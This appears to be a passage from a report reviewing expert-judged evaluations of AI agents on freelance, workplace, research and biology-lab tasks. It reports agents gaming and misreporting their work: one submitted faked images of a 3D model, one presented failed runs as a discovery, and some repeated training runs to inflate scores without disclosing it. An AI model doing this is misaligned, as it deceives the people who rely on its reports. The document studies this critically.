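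One of GPT-5.5's submissions suggests why. The project required a 3D model, and the agent included faked pictures of it. A reviewer could detect the fakes only by opening the model in the right software and examining its shape. A judge that can't use the software well has to rely on the pictures, much as a judge reading a transcript may rely on the agent's confident closing message.

### Work at a research organisation

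Employers can also test agents on their own staff's work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) describe how Epoch AI gave models tasks like those its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the test covered 11 tasks and six models.

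The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, but every piece of work they submitted would have had to be revised or rejected. The requirements they missed tended to be the harder ones. For example, the models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into workable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a low limit on answer length that 22% of its runs produced no answer, then presented these failures as a discovery about the models it was testing.

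In November, Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reported that these two newer models and four others all fell short of the standard for employees. Fable 5.2 had succeeded on the Remote Labor Index, but that test includes different work and defines success differently. Epoch AI had also removed a basic chart-making task from its own test because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that work. If testers keep removing the tasks that agents can do, agents will always fail the ones that remain, so the list of removed tasks becomes as informative as the score.

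### Research questions without a known answer

Research is even harder to grade, because nobody knows the right answer in advance. One solution is to use a question that people have recently answered and test models whose training data predates the answer.

For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a new way to train language models further. They compared the results with a recent method invented by humans, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Each agent had 3,000 hours of graphics processor time and no internet access. A program could measure how much each method improved a model, but people had to decide whether the method was new and whether the improvement was real.

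Their review changed the result considerably. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it made training much slower, and some of its gain came from outside the rules of the task. After allowing for both, the researchers put its gain at 15%, most of which seemed to come from methods Sol already knew. Epoch AI put Fable 5's gain at 2%, which Owen and Bye treat as no improvement.

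Both agents' write-ups made the results look better than they were. When the agents stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best results. Training involves chance, so this makes even a useless method look good. If ten runs of such a method vary randomly around the original score, the best will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above it. Fable 5's report mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them.

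The transcripts show that both agents recognised the repeats would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described the repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of a model in training). Owen and Bye still don't conclude that the agents intended to cheat, since confused or inconsistent behaviour could look similar.

The researchers also tested whether the agents failed only because they couldn't think of the right idea. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had probably seen the human paper in training, and both showed signs of remembering its details. Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding the human method without crediting it. Fable 5.1 tried the method but gave it up after several bad results. In another run, Fable 5 received the paper's text. None of them matched the original gain, so knowing the idea was not enough. The test has used only one human invention so far,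 and another might be easier or harder to rediscover.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave an agent research questions that had no score to improve. These were the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to a leading AI conference but not yet made public. One was about the personalities that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data differs from the data a model was built for. The agent, running Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 for model fees and access to graphics processors. The researchers who wrote the papers then reviewed its work as they would a conference submission.

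The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing servers, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People had to fix a fault in the harness, and they also extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing. Before the experiment, nine of the 11 colleagues who answered the question predicted that the agents would hit errors they couldn't resolve.

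Reviewers gave the two papers scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. They liked the literature reviews and found a few minor results interesting, but considered the experiments poorly chosen and the writing almost impossible to follow. The agents had started with reasonable ideas, similar to those the human researchers had first tried, but abandoned the most ambitious ones after small, weak experiments. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents spent less than half of their budget for model fees.

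The agents also had warnings that their papers weren't good enough. A separate copy of the model reviewed each draft, never recommended acceptance, and found many of the flaws that the human experts later found. For example, the agent in the second project tested six signals, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal would. The human reviewer called this "a huge leap", and the AI reviewer had made the same objection. The agents mostly responded to such criticism by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of running better experiments.

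This resembles a knowing-doing gap, but there are other explanations. The AI reviews listed serious flaws alongside many small ones, so the agents may not have known which mattered most. The AI reviewer might also have rejected any paper it was given. Both papers were bad, so the experiment couldn't show whether it would have recognised a good one.

Unlike Owen and Bye, Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments. Their agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence contradicted them. The difference may be due to the models or to the tasks. Owen and Bye's agents had a score to beat, while Kirgis and colleagues' agents could write an honest paper about an idea that hadn't worked.

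Two papers are too few to show how often agents would succeed. The colleagues' median forecast was a 30% chance of at least a weak recommendation to accept, and if that was right for each paper, both would fail 49% of the time. The descriptions of what went wrong are more informative than the count. Another run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex harness, reproduced nearly all the same failures.

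The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, had their own preferred answers, and helped to write the study. Hiding the author, as METR did, would remove one source of bias, but ordinary blind reviewing is also unreliable. Kirgis and colleagues cite two experiments at the same AI conference in which separate committees judged the same papers and disagreed on about a quarter of their decisions.

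### When people act on a model's advice

A model can also affect the world through a person who follows its advice. Its explanation might be correct and still not help if the person asks the wrong question, misunderstands the answer or lacks the manual skill to carry it out. Scoring the model's answers can't show whether people succeed with them, so testers have to give some people access to the model, withhold it from others, and compare what each group achieves.

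Leading models had outperformed experts on written tests of biological knowledge and problem-solving, which is partly why biosecurity researchers worry that models could help untrained people acquire dangerous skills. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a trial to measure whether this ability helped 153 people with little laboratory experience in a real laboratory.

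The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and leading models from mid-2025, with the models' safety filters switched off, and the other 76 to use the internet without language models. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on a series of laboratory tasks, and assessors judged the results without knowing which group each participant was in.

Four people with a model completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five without one (6.6%). Because so few people succeeded in either group, this doesn't show that the models were useless. The result is compatible with a model cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6.

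The results for partial progress were more favourable to the models. The researchers divided the work into 22 steps, and at 21 of them a larger share of the group with models reached the step. An analysis that combined all the tasks estimated that having a model made a person about 1.4 times as likely to succeed on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than a planned analysis would be. The estimate suggests a modest benefit and makes a very large one unlikely.

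Models helped novices much more on computer-based tests. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to a model raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to more than 17%. On one test that required long answers, novices with and without a model did about equally well. The two studies used different people, models and tasks, so we can't attribute the contrast to the laboratory alone. But we would expect it if models can supply answers more easily than physical skills.

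Records from the laboratory trial support this. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Some of the models' advice was wrong. In one task, participants with a model submitted their first request for materials sooner, but the two groups asked for the right materials at similar rates. By the end, participants who had used the models found them less helpful than they had near the start, while those without them had become more convinced that a model would have helped.

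METR's earlier randomised trial found that AI tools slowed experienced open-source developers down in early 2025, when the best models could already complete 40% to 52% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified on their own. Part of the reason may be the time spent correcting code that works but isn't ready to use.

### What expert judgement costs

These tests take far more human time than automated checks. If everyone in the laboratory trial had attended every session, the participants alone would have spent almost 24,000 hours in the laboratory. Reviewing research takes less time but requires reviewers who are harder to find, and Kirgis and colleagues say this limited them to two papers. Running the agents can also be expensive. At $150 each, the 218 freelance projects that Fable 5 attempted in July could have cost up to $32,700 before anyone reviewed the results.

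By the time such a study is finished, its models may be out of date. The laboratory trial ended in August 2025, and Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026. METR's maintainer study appeared in March 2026, but its newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5. Neither shows what current models can do. People also keep citing old figures. On 8 November 2026, a reader commenting on Hong, Burnham and Bye's article still gave 2.5% as the best score on the Remote Labor Index, although Fable 5 had reached 16.1% by July. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 the day after the comment.

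Testers can make these studies easier to repeat by saving their materials. Mazeika and colleagues kept 230 of their 240 projects private, so that future agents are less likely to have seen them in training. Reviewers should also re-judge some older work in each new round. If they accept less of it than before, their standards have risen, and the new agents' scores will look too low.

Automated tests can also reduce the number of cases experts have to read. METR's maintainers reviewed every AI change that passed the tests but only 31 that failed, and METR counted the other failures as rejections. To check this shortcut, METR looked at the 27 tasks those 31 changes came from and found only one where the tests had rejected acceptable code. The same method would work for other jobs with a reliable minimum requirement, such as a file that opens or a program that runs. Reviewers would need to keep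 sampling the failures, because a faulty test could otherwise discard good work unnoticed.
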